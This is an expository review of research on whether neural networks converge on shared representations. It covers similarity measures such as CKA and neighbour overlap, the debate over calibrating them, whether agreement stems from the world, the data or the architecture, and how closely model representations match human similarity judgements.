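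Koepke and colleagues also used longer captions to test whether the language models had simply lacked information. They had an AI model describe photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into labelled classes, in up to 500 words. Agreement improved with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, agreement between images and text reached 83–92% of the agreement between two image networks, but it reached only 51–58% when measured by the rank correlation of all the distances. Three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA, which helps explain why it gave the higher figure.

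In one of their results, however, the rank correlation within single classes, such as pictures of one breed of dog, reached 77–85% of the level for two image networks, a higher share than for the whole collection. We would expect a lower share within classes if the networks agreed only on broad categories. Agreement on the very nearest neighbours does break down in the huge sets, but the distinction between "coarse" and "fine" may be too simple to describe the agreement that remains.

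### Neighbours, trees and distances

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that uses them. The contrast that Gröger and colleagues found might therefore be between local and global structure, or between which points are neighbours and how far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with a global measure that ignores distances. A *minimum spanning tree* joins all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links, and has n − 1 links for n inputs. The measure counts how many links the trees of two networks share. In the example with A, B, C and D, both trees have the links A–B, B–C and C–D, so the overlap is perfect despite the different distances.

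For the same number of pairs, 204, tree overlap was above chance in every one after calibration, and it generally rose with the size of the networks. You and colleagues then made both measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)| / t),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and t sets how much mismatch to tolerate. A link that is 10% longer in one network keeps 91% of its weight when t is 1, 39% when t is 0.1, and almost none when t is 0.01.

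| Tolerance t | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, since a smaller t penalises the same mismatch more heavily. The more informative results are that the advantage of larger networks also shrank and that local and global scores fell together. You et al. conclude that networks converge at both scales on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart those inputs are. The same pattern appeared in networks for video and text.

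But tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs, so the tree may not measure anything new.

### Did the studies ask the same question?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies conflict because their tests differ in strength. It re-examines each piece of evidence, and the results weaken several of the conclusions.

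Shi and colleagues point out that if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Only the remaining links, which they call bridges, add information beyond nearest neighbours. In the example with two clumps, the single link across the gap is a bridge. In 136 pairings of an image network with a language model, about 88% of the shared tree links were nearest-neighbour links. In nearly all pairs, the networks shared more bridges than expected by chance, so they have some global structure in common, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger networks share more of it.

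Like Koepke and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that overlap fell on larger test sets. With k fixed at 10, the median overlap between image networks and language models dropped from 0.091 for 256 photographs to 0.0085 for 16,384. They attribute this at least partly to scale, because the tenth-nearest neighbour is much closer in a larger set. Koepke and colleagues also describe a fixed k as a test that gets finer as the set grows, so the remaining disagreement is about what convergence requires. A single shared representation would have to pass the finer test too. This is possible, since language models of the same design trained from different random starting values showed almost no decline.

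Their most important objection is that the calibration method of Gröger and colleagues can lower the score of a well-matched layer because another layer is noisy. Suppose that layer 5 of a language model matches an image network with a CKA of 0.50 and has a chance level of 0.10, while layer 20 scores 0.40 and has a chance level of 0.35. The method uses the best real score, from layer 5, and the best shuffled score, from layer 20, so the threshold is near 0.35 and the calibrated score is about 0.23. Calibrating layer 5 separately gives about 0.44. The method is a sound way to check that the best match is better than chance, but it is less reliable for comparing networks of different sizes if the noisiest layer gets noisier as networks grow.

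Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. A trend of 1 means the score always rises with model size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Language models | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In each family, the threshold followed the layer with the highest chance level. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence is limited because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each. Contrary to one prediction, the LLaMA-1 trend still reversed when they calibrated every pair of layers separately before choosing the best pair.

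Huh and colleagues had also capped extreme values in the representations before comparing them, and this smaller decision had an even larger effect. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, after subtracting the average score for shuffled data, the trends for CKA and neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 with capping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This is only one model family at one depth, but the trend reversed even for neighbour overlap, which was supposed to be the robust measure.

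Shi and colleagues also tested whether image and language networks differ like the two networks in the A, B, C and D example, where one stretches the other's distances but keeps them in the same order. Allowing for any such stretching, beyond a simple change of scale and starting point, explained a median of about 0.1% of the mismatch or less, so the networks differ in which pairs they place closer together.

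Newer evidence supports a stronger form of agreement, but it compares how networks act on their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction inside a network that most increases its tendency to produce that word or, for an image classifier, its tendency to predict a given class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one network's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fitting. Rotating a word's direction into the text input of an image generator changed the object in the picture. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so this match involves more than shared neighbours. But it is approximate, and two networks could match in this way and still arrange photographs and captions differently.

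### Every measure of convergence has weights

Comparing two representations is a judgement of similarity, so the ugly duckling theorem applies to it. Suppose we describe each network by three yes-or-no facts, such as whether it places the whale nearer to the cow than to the herring. As with the birds, two networks that differ on one fact share as many predicates as two that differ on all three. If every predicate counted equally, any two distinguishable networks would be equally alike, and one network could converge on another only by becoming identical to it.

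Every useful measure of convergence therefore gives some relations more weight than others.

| Measure | What counts | What has no weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | which inputs are among the k nearest | the order and distance of those neighbours, and everything farther away |
| Tree overlap | which links join all the inputs most cheaply | the lengths of the links, and all other pairs |
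| Rank correlation of distances | the order of all the distances | how large the differences between them are |
| CKA | all similarities, with large ones counting most | the overall scale |

Researchers add further weights when they choose k, the test pictures, the layer and how to treat extreme values. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that there is no standard outside the comparison for a good score, which is why researchers are still arguing over the measures after a decade. It adds that the choice of what to compare can also determine a conclusion before the data are considered.

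We could try to judge the measures by their results. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) ranks them by how well they separate families of models. It acknowledges that this relies on a human intuition that models from one family belong together, and advises researchers to choose a measure that suits their goal. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that no single measure is complete and combines several into one. Any rule for combining them is another set of weights.

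The ordering by strength that Shi and colleagues propose avoids some of these choices. When two networks agree exactly, each of the following facts implies the ones below it:

1. All distances are the same.
2. All distances are the same apart from a common scale, which is what a CKA of 1 requires.
3. All distances come in the same order.
4. Each input ranks the others in the same order.
5. Each input has the same k nearest neighbours.

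The networks with A, B, C and D fail the second test and pass the third, fourth and fifth. If two networks passed the first test, their neighbours and distances would both match, so nobody would need to decide how much one matters compared with the other. Marshall's account of overall resemblance similarly avoided weighing colour against neck length, by requiring a thing to be at least as similar in every respect.

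It also has a similar drawback, because some tests are not comparable. Tree overlap follows from the third test but not from the fourth. Suppose four inputs form a near-rectangle, with A close to B, C close to D, A opposite C and B opposite D. The tree joins the two pairs through whichever of A–C and B–D is shorter, so a slight change in these distances can change the tree while each input still ranks the other three in the same order. Two networks may therefore pass a test on neighbours and fail one on trees, or the other way round, and the ordering does not determine which result matters more.

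Real networks never agree exactly, so researchers have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Implications that hold for exact agreement can then fail. A CKA of exactly 1 guarantees identical neighbours, but the two networks with clumped inputs have a CKA of 0.999, which would satisfy almost any tolerance, and share no nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues allow for this by calling one test stronger than another only if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second, with the tolerances included. By that definition, "CKA above 0.99" is not stronger than "neighbour overlap above one half", because these two networks pass the first test and fail the second.

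The top of the ordering also depends on weights, because it uses each network's distances as they are. In the film example, multiplying one number in every film's list by 3 changed the similarities but not the model's predictions. Two networks that differed only in this way would fail the first test, even though they make identical predictions.

Two networks could both pass every test on the list and still differ on new inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot solve the *disjunction problem*. If a detector responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it is hard to say whether the detector represents "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". Grue raises the same difficulty. A network that groups stones by whether they are green and one that groups them by whether they are grue will assign the same neighbours to every emerald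 examined before 2030. Agreement on test inputs is evidence that two networks will agree on similar inputs, but it cannot show that they project the same predicates everywhere.

How much agreement is enough depends partly on how people want to use it. Someone looking for "dog" in an unfamiliar network may only need the network to separate dogs from cats and furniture, and the evidence for shared structure at that level is fairly good. Relying on a network to determine which of two similar cases is closer to a third requires agreement on the order of distances, and image and language networks still differ considerably on that order.

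## Does the agreement come from the world, the data or the design of the networks?

Networks could agree about which inputs are alike for at least three reasons. They may have learned about the same world, the explanation Huh and colleagues favour. They may have learned from the same human-made data, since most train on photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. Or they may share inductive biases, because engineers build them from similar parts and train them in similar ways.

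All three could be partly true, but they make different predictions about what happens when researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

| What changes | If the shared world is responsible | If shared data are responsible | If shared design is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data, with the same subject matter | agreement survives | agreement falls | agreement survives |
| Objective | agreement survives if both tasks need the same facts | agreement mostly survives | agreement falls |
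| Architecture | agreement survives | agreement survives | agreement falls |
| Training removed altogether | no agreement | no agreement | agreement remains |

Researchers can test whether the agreement comes from the design of the networks by changing the objective or the architecture, but this can't separate the influence of the world from that of the data. To do that, they need data about the same things from a different source, which is much harder to find.

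### Changing one thing at a time

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 image networks on 22,248 pictures of objects. They broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for pictures of animals. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single network gives about 0.84, so that is the practical ceiling.

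They then averaged the scores for each network and compared networks that differed mainly in one respect:

- **Architecture.** Among 64 networks of four types, all trained to classify the same photographs, type made no reliable difference.
- **Objective.** Among 23 networks with the same design and photographs but different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions. All 23 scored low compared with the full set.
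- **Data.** A larger version of the same photograph collection made no measurable difference. In a separate set of four networks that differed only in their data, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored up to 0.106.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice or dataset accounts for the shared dimensions. We would expect this if the networks were learning the structure of the visual world. But some of the comparisons involved only nine or ten networks and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

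The average score can also hide the effect of architecture. Suppose half of all networks had one architecture and half had another, and each network agreed only with networks that shared its architecture. Every network would have the same average score, so comparing averages would show no effect of architecture even though it explained all the agreement.

More direct tests of design find larger effects. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 trained language models with untrained versions that had random parameters. Average CKA fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the measured convergence comes from architecture.

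That conclusion may be too strong. Training lowered the agreement, but it may have done so by replacing the original similarities with different ones that the networks also share. Mahner and colleagues found that untrained image networks scored near the bottom of a scale that mainly measures similarity to trained networks. Two untrained networks can apparently resemble each other without resembling their trained versions.

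A network's design can still supply structure useful for a task. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) used recordings from particle detectors, which look nothing like photographs. A simple classifier given the output of an untrained network did better than always guessing the most common class. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, this gain was larger than the further gain from training the network. But this result is about usefulness, and two networks can be equally useful without arranging events in the same way.

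For language models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture family predicted agreement better than the organisation that trained the model or the source of its data. This isn't decisive because, according to the paper, architecture tends to go together with particular kinds of data. It also found that three of four models reliably grouped concepts on related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms. Words on related topics often occur in the same texts, so this favours the data explanation over a shared grasp of meaning.

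### Models of molecules and materials

Chemistry offers a test that depends less on human taste, because people don't choose which atoms to study by how they look. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters, and others receive the 3D positions of its atoms. These two kinds of model agreed with each other more than image and language networks do.

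Agreement persisted despite this change of input channel, but the change was mild. The molecules were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the string already contained most of the information the positions would provide.

Models of materials also grew closer to the best model as they got better at predicting energies, as we would expect if the agreement came from the world they share. The MACE-OFF family was an exception: it predicted the energies of small molecules well but organised the molecules differently from the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had learned a solution that would not work for a wider range of chemistry, and it did do worse than a rival on a more varied test.

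Their most informative result separates the effect of the data from that of the design. On materials like those in the training data, two models with different architectures and the same dataset were more alike than two with the same architecture and different datasets. On unfamiliar molecules, the models instead clustered by architecture. They also predicted poorly on these molecules and represented nearly the same limited information. So networks can agree closely because they have all missed the same things, and a high similarity score on unfamiliar inputs may be a sign of this shared failure.

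Even good models may agree partly because of their training data. Most of the three-dimensional models learned from simulations, which calculate energies using approximations that physicists chose. Models that learned from the same approximation could have learned the same errors as well as the same real properties of matter. MACE-OFF disagrees with the others, but it learned from a different approximation and different molecules, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

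### Translation without paired examples

Text models provide some of the best evidence that agreement between networks can extend beyond which items are neighbours. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that converts one model's embeddings of text into another's. It works without information about which embeddings came from the same text, so it has to rely on the overall shape of the two collections.

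In one test, researchers ranked 8,192 candidate embeddings from the second model by their similarity to each converted embedding. The embedding of the same text came first 99% of the time, with an average rank of 1.19. Without conversion, the average rank was about 4,169, which is no better than guessing. A standard method for matching two collections of points gave an average rank of 2,774.

Translating between two models would be very hard if they had little structure in common. But text models all learn from human writing and could inherit the same structure from it, so translation can succeed whether or not that structure matches the world.

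### Equal behaviour with unequal internals

The shared-world explanation assumes that if two networks both predict the world accurately, their internal representations will be similar. But accurate prediction only guarantees that their outputs are similar.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for a broad class of networks that includes many language models and image classifiers. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations vary in enough directions, then each representation is a reversible linear transformation of the other. Such a transformation can stretch one axis, as in the film example, so networks with identical outputs can still differ in the distances between their representations.

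Even this guarantee no longer holds if the probabilities are only nearly the same. Suppose two networks place pictures at four points on a circle, with one point for each label.

| Position | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| top | cat | cat |
| right | dog | car |
| bottom | car | dog |
| left | truck | truck |

Each label's score is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the picture and the label. The correct label therefore scores 10, the labels on either side score 0, and the one opposite scores −10. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so the correct label gets

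e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 1 + 1 + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.9999.

Both networks are almost always right and almost always certain, but the first places cats next to dogs and opposite cars, while the second places cats next to cars and opposite dogs. No rotation or stretching turns one arrangement into the other. The networks' behaviour differs only in tiny probabilities. For a cat, the first network gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and "car" about 2 in a billion, and the second swaps these values.

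Nielsen and colleagues prove that the difference in behaviour can be made as small as we like while the representations stay this dissimilar. They found a similar effect in two networks trained on the same small pictures. The networks' errors were almost equal, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Both put trucks next to cars, so training did fix some neighbours. These networks had to fit ten classes into two dimensions. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be less severe in large models.

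Behaviour can also determine part of a system's internal structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes systems that have hidden states and respond to inputs. In some situations, one smallest system produces a given behaviour, and every other system with that behaviour maps onto it, so they all share a core, whatever else each contains. The original result requires identical behaviour, and the paper seeks a version that allows small differences.

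*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of unequal internals, using a picture of a skull. It studies small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so a single picture shows everything a network does. The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, with no fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to copy the skull, starting from random parameters and using gradient descent, the standard method of reducing errors step by step.

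The two skulls look the same, but pictures of each internal unit's activity look very different in the two networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to features like the eyes and mouth. Changing one parameter can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, the units form a disorderly patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output, and changing a parameter smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation" because it splits one regularity across several mechanisms and mixes up things that should vary separately.

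One objection is that the copy might look tidy if we combined its units differently. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of axes, and also changed parameters in random directions, and the contrast remained. A more serious objection is that one picture is very little data. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might do better by representing symmetry once and reusing it. Kumar and colleagues accept that this is possible but have not tested it. They also accept that the designs of large models might help.

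It is also unclear what made the bred network tidy. In an earlier experiment, the same breeding algorithm produced bloated networks when it had a fixed target and no human choosing, so the algorithm alone does not explain the tidiness. It may have come from Picbreeder's visitors, since people like symmetry and kept selecting for it. If so, the tidy network is poor evidence that the world itself causes anything that models it to form tidy representations.

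Two follow-up papers fit this reading. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that tidy representations are rare among all those that solve a problem. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to produce them by adding to training a learned term that rewards regular patterns, so engineers supply the preference.

The order of training can also have a lasting effect on a network's representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) started pairs of small networks from identical parameters. One learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then received exactly the same training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, but their average CKA was 0.86 and they gave different answers for about 3% of images. In a longer run with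 five pairs, 50,000 steps of shared training did not remove the difference.

New classifiers trained on the two representations did equally well when they had enough labelled examples, so the networks had kept much the same information about the digits but arranged it differently. A CKA of 0.86 is still a lot of agreement, and these were small networks on an easy task. But both networks in each pair had the same data and design, so neither factor can explain why their representations differed.

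Shi and colleagues suggest that different causes may control different kinds of agreement. In a simple linear network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, the last stage can undo any reversible mixing of the compressed numbers. Networks with different distances between their compressed representations can therefore be equally accurate, and the training procedure determines which distances emerge. In a second simple model, two objectives produced the same order of distances but different values. Both results are theorems, and several of their predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the assumptions.

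### What is a shared representation about?

All these comparisons match one network's patterns with another's, which does not solve the disjunction problem that Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren raise in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. If a detector responds to both horses and dark cows, finding the same detector in a second network would not show whether it means "horse" or "horse or dark cow".

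Landau and Keren look for the answer in the function of internal states. According to one influential philosophical theory, an internal state represents whatever evolution selected it to track. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment is a problem for this theory. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so according to the theory he has no thoughts about anything. Neural networks have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which learning from feedback can also give a state its function.

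On that view, researchers have to find out how the rest of the network uses a pattern. Two image networks might each contain a pattern that responds to wolves in snow, which later layers use to produce the label "wolf" in one network and "winter" in the other. The patterns could match perfectly and still have different functions.

Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence for convergence is compatible with a weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This seems right if alignment scores are the only evidence. Other experiments move a direction from one network into another and check what it does, as with the image generator that drew a different object. These experiments partly test function.

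### Would broader data remove the human influence?

The data explanation is close to Stakenborg's suspicion that networks agree because of how people gather data. People choose what to record as well as which instruments to use, so an image network and a language model may agree about cars because the same people photograph cars and write about them.

Defenders of convergence can reply that any one dataset has its accidents, but a broad enough mixture will cancel them out and leave only the structure of the world. This is true of some accidents. Suppose that a network estimates how often two things occur together from n examples. Its error is roughly

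b + c/√n,

where b is a bias that all the examples share and c/√n is the typical size of the random error. Four times as many examples halve the second term and do nothing to the first.

Bangachev and colleagues found a pattern like the second term. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and the mismatch shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency. So more data probably removes random disagreements, but it won't remove a bias that every source shares. If people mostly photograph wolves in snow, a model trained on a billion more of their photographs will still associate wolves with snow.

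Variety of sources should therefore matter more than the quantity of data, and the controlled studies mostly support this. Training an image network on varied objects instead of faces made it more typical, whereas using a larger collection of similar photographs did not. Edamadaka and colleagues also call for more diverse data, because models trained on different materials datasets often captured different information. But none of these studies tested the reply in the most important case, where people had no part in selecting the data.

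The argument from human-made data also has limits. People decide to photograph dogs, but not how many legs dogs have. The reader who replied to Stakenborg also reported that learning which things occur together worked on gene activity as well as text. The method scored 0.902 on a test where cosine similarity scored 0.534 and guessing would score 0.5. Human choices affect which regularities get into the data, and therefore which predicates can have any weight, but the world still strongly influences what those predicates predict.

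### What would favour each explanation?

The best evidence that the agreement comes from the world would be agreement between networks that have as little else in common as possible. One could learn from internet photographs, and another, with a different design, from sonar or radar recorded at random times and places. If their similarity rankings for objects that both could detect matched, and matched more closely as the networks became more accurate, shared human choices would be an unlikely explanation.

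Researchers could test whether the agreement comes from the data by planting the same false regularity in two otherwise different collections, for example by editing the pictures and captions so that cows appear only at night. If networks of different designs then placed cows near owls, that agreement could not come from the world. It would be weaker evidence for the data explanation if networks trained on the same subject matter agreed more when their data also came from the same source.

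If the design of the networks explains the agreement, networks with the same architecture should resemble each other more than networks trained on the same data, even on familiar inputs. On those inputs, however, the chemistry models resembled each other more when they shared data than when they shared an architecture. The design explanation also predicts that trained networks will agree on the same pairs of inputs as their untrained versions do. Researchers could check this by comparing each trained network with untrained copies of the others.

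## Are the shared abstractions the ones humans use?

Networks can agree with each other and still group things differently from people. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe a test with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. When asked to pick the odd one out, most people choose the starfish. Most vision models choose the cat, because they give more weight to superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background. A score comparing two of these models would count their shared choice as convergence.

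### Measuring agreement with people

Someone who picks the starfish in this *odd-one-out task* judges the fox and the cat to be the most similar pair. Researchers get a network's choice by calculating the similarity of each pair from the network's representations and picking the picture outside the most similar pair. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) measured alignment by how often a network's choice matches a person's.

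Much of the research uses THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made about pictures of 1,854 objects. Guessing would match a third of the choices. Because people disagree, even the best possible model would match only about two-thirds, so 50% accuracy is halfway between guessing and the maximum.

People can also rate the similarity of two objects from 0 to 10, or arrange pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. Researchers then check whether the network's similarities fall in the same order as people's. A good match on any of these tests is evidence that the network weights features similarly to people, but not that either weighting is right.

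### Which dimensions do people and networks use?

Researchers also use the choices to infer which features people weight. They give each object a number on each of several dimensions, and model the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers on each dimension and adding up the products. They look for the numbers that best predict the choices. For THINGS, about 66 dimensions are enough. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists them with labels such as "animal-related", "red", "long or thin" and "valuable or precious".

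The method requires the numbers to be zero or more, and favours solutions in which most are zero. Without a rule like this, researchers could rotate the axes and get different dimensions with the same similarities, as with the dot on the screen. The list therefore depends partly on the method, but researchers can apply the same method to a network and compare the results.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) did this with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, and a correlation of 0.55 between the two sets of similarities. People's dimensions were mostly about what things are, such as food, while the network's were mostly about how things look or mixed the two, as in "green and organic". Dimensions that seemed to match also differed.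 The network's "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh, perhaps because cages are good predictors of animals in photographs. People and the network often made the same choice using different dimensions, so matching choices don't show that they weight dimensions the same way.

Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions. Later research has looked more closely at what language adds. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the THINGS questions to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short definition, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. Each model had 66 dimensions, and 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with a human dimension.

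The models did best on broad categories. A simple classifier put 83% of objects into the correct category out of 18 when it used ChatGPT's dimensions, compared with 87% when it used the human dimensions. The models also separated some things that people's dimensions put together, such as fruits and vegetables. But neither model had a dimension for "red" or "black". For ChatGPT this may be partly an artefact of the test, because it worked from definitions that left out most of what the pictures showed, but Gemini saw the pictures and still gave colour little weight.

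Language models do have information about which colours are alike. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), GPT models judged the similarity of colours, sounds and other sensations. Their answers reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, which places notes an octave apart close together, as Goodman said many listeners hear them. So a model can have much the same concept of red as people do and still hardly use it when comparing a fire engine with a tomato.

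A single model can also have more than one set of similarities. Du and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to pick the odd one out, and separately measured the distances between its representations. Its answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but its distances at only 0.42. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites similar evidence that language models organise concepts differently from task to task, while people organise them stably across cultures. Researchers who ask whether a model shares human concepts therefore have to say whether they mean its answers or its internal distances.

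### Words and categories

Pictures of objects cover only some of the concepts people use. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four language models rated about 4,442 words. Some questions were about emotion or imagery, such as how exciting "flower" is. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

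Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that the model agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory questions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of those comparisons on the senses and movement involved GPT-4. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on questions related to vision. These results fit the idea that concepts depend on what an observer can detect, since none of the models had a body. But these were early models, and the study tested their reports about human experience, not how they would group things for their own use.

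Language models broadly agree with people about which items belong together, but capture finer distinctions within categories poorly. Shani and Soffer (2025) found this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which compared more than 40 models with classic data on human categories. The data included work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who had people judge how good an example of a category each item was. For instance, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

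Shani and Soffer also measured how well each set of categories trades off compactness against the information it keeps, and the models did better than people. If efficient compression alone determined which concepts are best, there would be more reason to call the models' concepts natural than ours. Shani and Soffer suggest that people keep "inefficient" detail because it helps them adapt to different contexts. This is plausible, and it would mean that human concepts have uses the measure doesn't account for.

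A model's size did not explain how closely it matched human categories. Encoder models, which read a whole passage at once to represent its meaning, matched them better than much larger models that generate text one word at a time.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that representations of captions can match human judgements of pictures better than image models' representations of the pictures themselves. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that models based on language models best explained human judgements of similarity. One likely reason is that a person has already chosen what to put in a caption. Whoever writes "a dog on a beach" has decided that the dog matters and the exact shade of the sand doesn't, so the text contains some human weights before any network learns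 from it.

### Adjusting a vision model with human judgements

If networks lack some of the weights people use, researchers can try to supply them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this in three steps in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*.

They began with SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, which represents each picture as a list of 1,152 numbers, x. They kept the model fixed and learned only a simple transformation of its output:

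x′ = Wx + b

Here W is a table of numbers that can stretch, shrink and mix the original features, and b is a list of numbers added to every picture's features. They chose W and b so that the new similarities predicted the human choices in THINGS. A penalty kept W close to a rescaling that treats every feature alike, so W departed from this only where doing so helped predict the human choices.

A made-up version of the fox, starfish and cat shows what such a transformation can do. Suppose a network has only two features.

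| Picture | Furry animal | Sandy background |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 1 | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Starfish | 0 | 2 |

If we multiply the numbers for each feature and add up the products, the fox has a similarity of 1 with the cat and 4 with the starfish, so the cat is the odd one out. Multiplying the first column by 3 and halving the second doesn't change the information the network has about each picture, but the fox's similarity becomes 9 with the cat and 1 with the starfish, so the starfish is now the odd one out.

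Because a single human choice doesn't show how close the decision was, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely people were to choose each picture, then fitted the transformation to those probabilities. SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, with a ceiling of 66.7%. Guessing would achieve one-third, so SigLIP went from about 33% to 85% of the possible gain over guessing.

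THINGS has too few pictures to retrain a large network, which would memorise them and lose many of its other skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore produced more data with the adjusted model, which acted as a "teacher" in place of people. They used it to sort more than a million photographs into 500 clusters, then drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each possible choice.

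Finally, they trained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities. The students had already learned by different methods, including classifying photographs, writing captions and finding patterns without labels. Another penalty kept the students' parameters close to their original values.

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new choices from 473 people at three levels of abstraction, which differ in how closely related the pictures are.

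| The three pictures | Match with people before | Match with people after | Match between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| from three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| all from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

(A model can score higher than people do because its target is the majority answer, which individuals often depart from.)

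Before the adjustment, the gap was biggest at the broadest level. One classifier, trained to recognise 1,000 classes of object, did hardly better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Its original training did little to prevent this, because a classifier isn't penalised for placing lizards near leaves as long as it can still tell them apart. After the adjustment, lizards were close to other animals.

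The first step is the most informative about weights. A fixed transformation of a model's output can't add information about a picture, so SigLIP must already have had most of what it needed to match people's choices. Ordinary training had supplied the features but had not weighted them as people do. The students also became more similar to each other after the adjustment. Adjusting networks to match human judgement can therefore make them converge, and such convergence is not evidence that the world favours the shared concepts.

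The adjusted models were also better at other tasks. When they had to learn new classes from one labelled picture each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This suggests that human weights reflect more than taste, since they helped the models generalise to new pictures. But people had defined the classes in these tests too, which gave models with more human-like weights an advantage. Predicting something people did not label, such as an object's mass or temperature, would be a better test.

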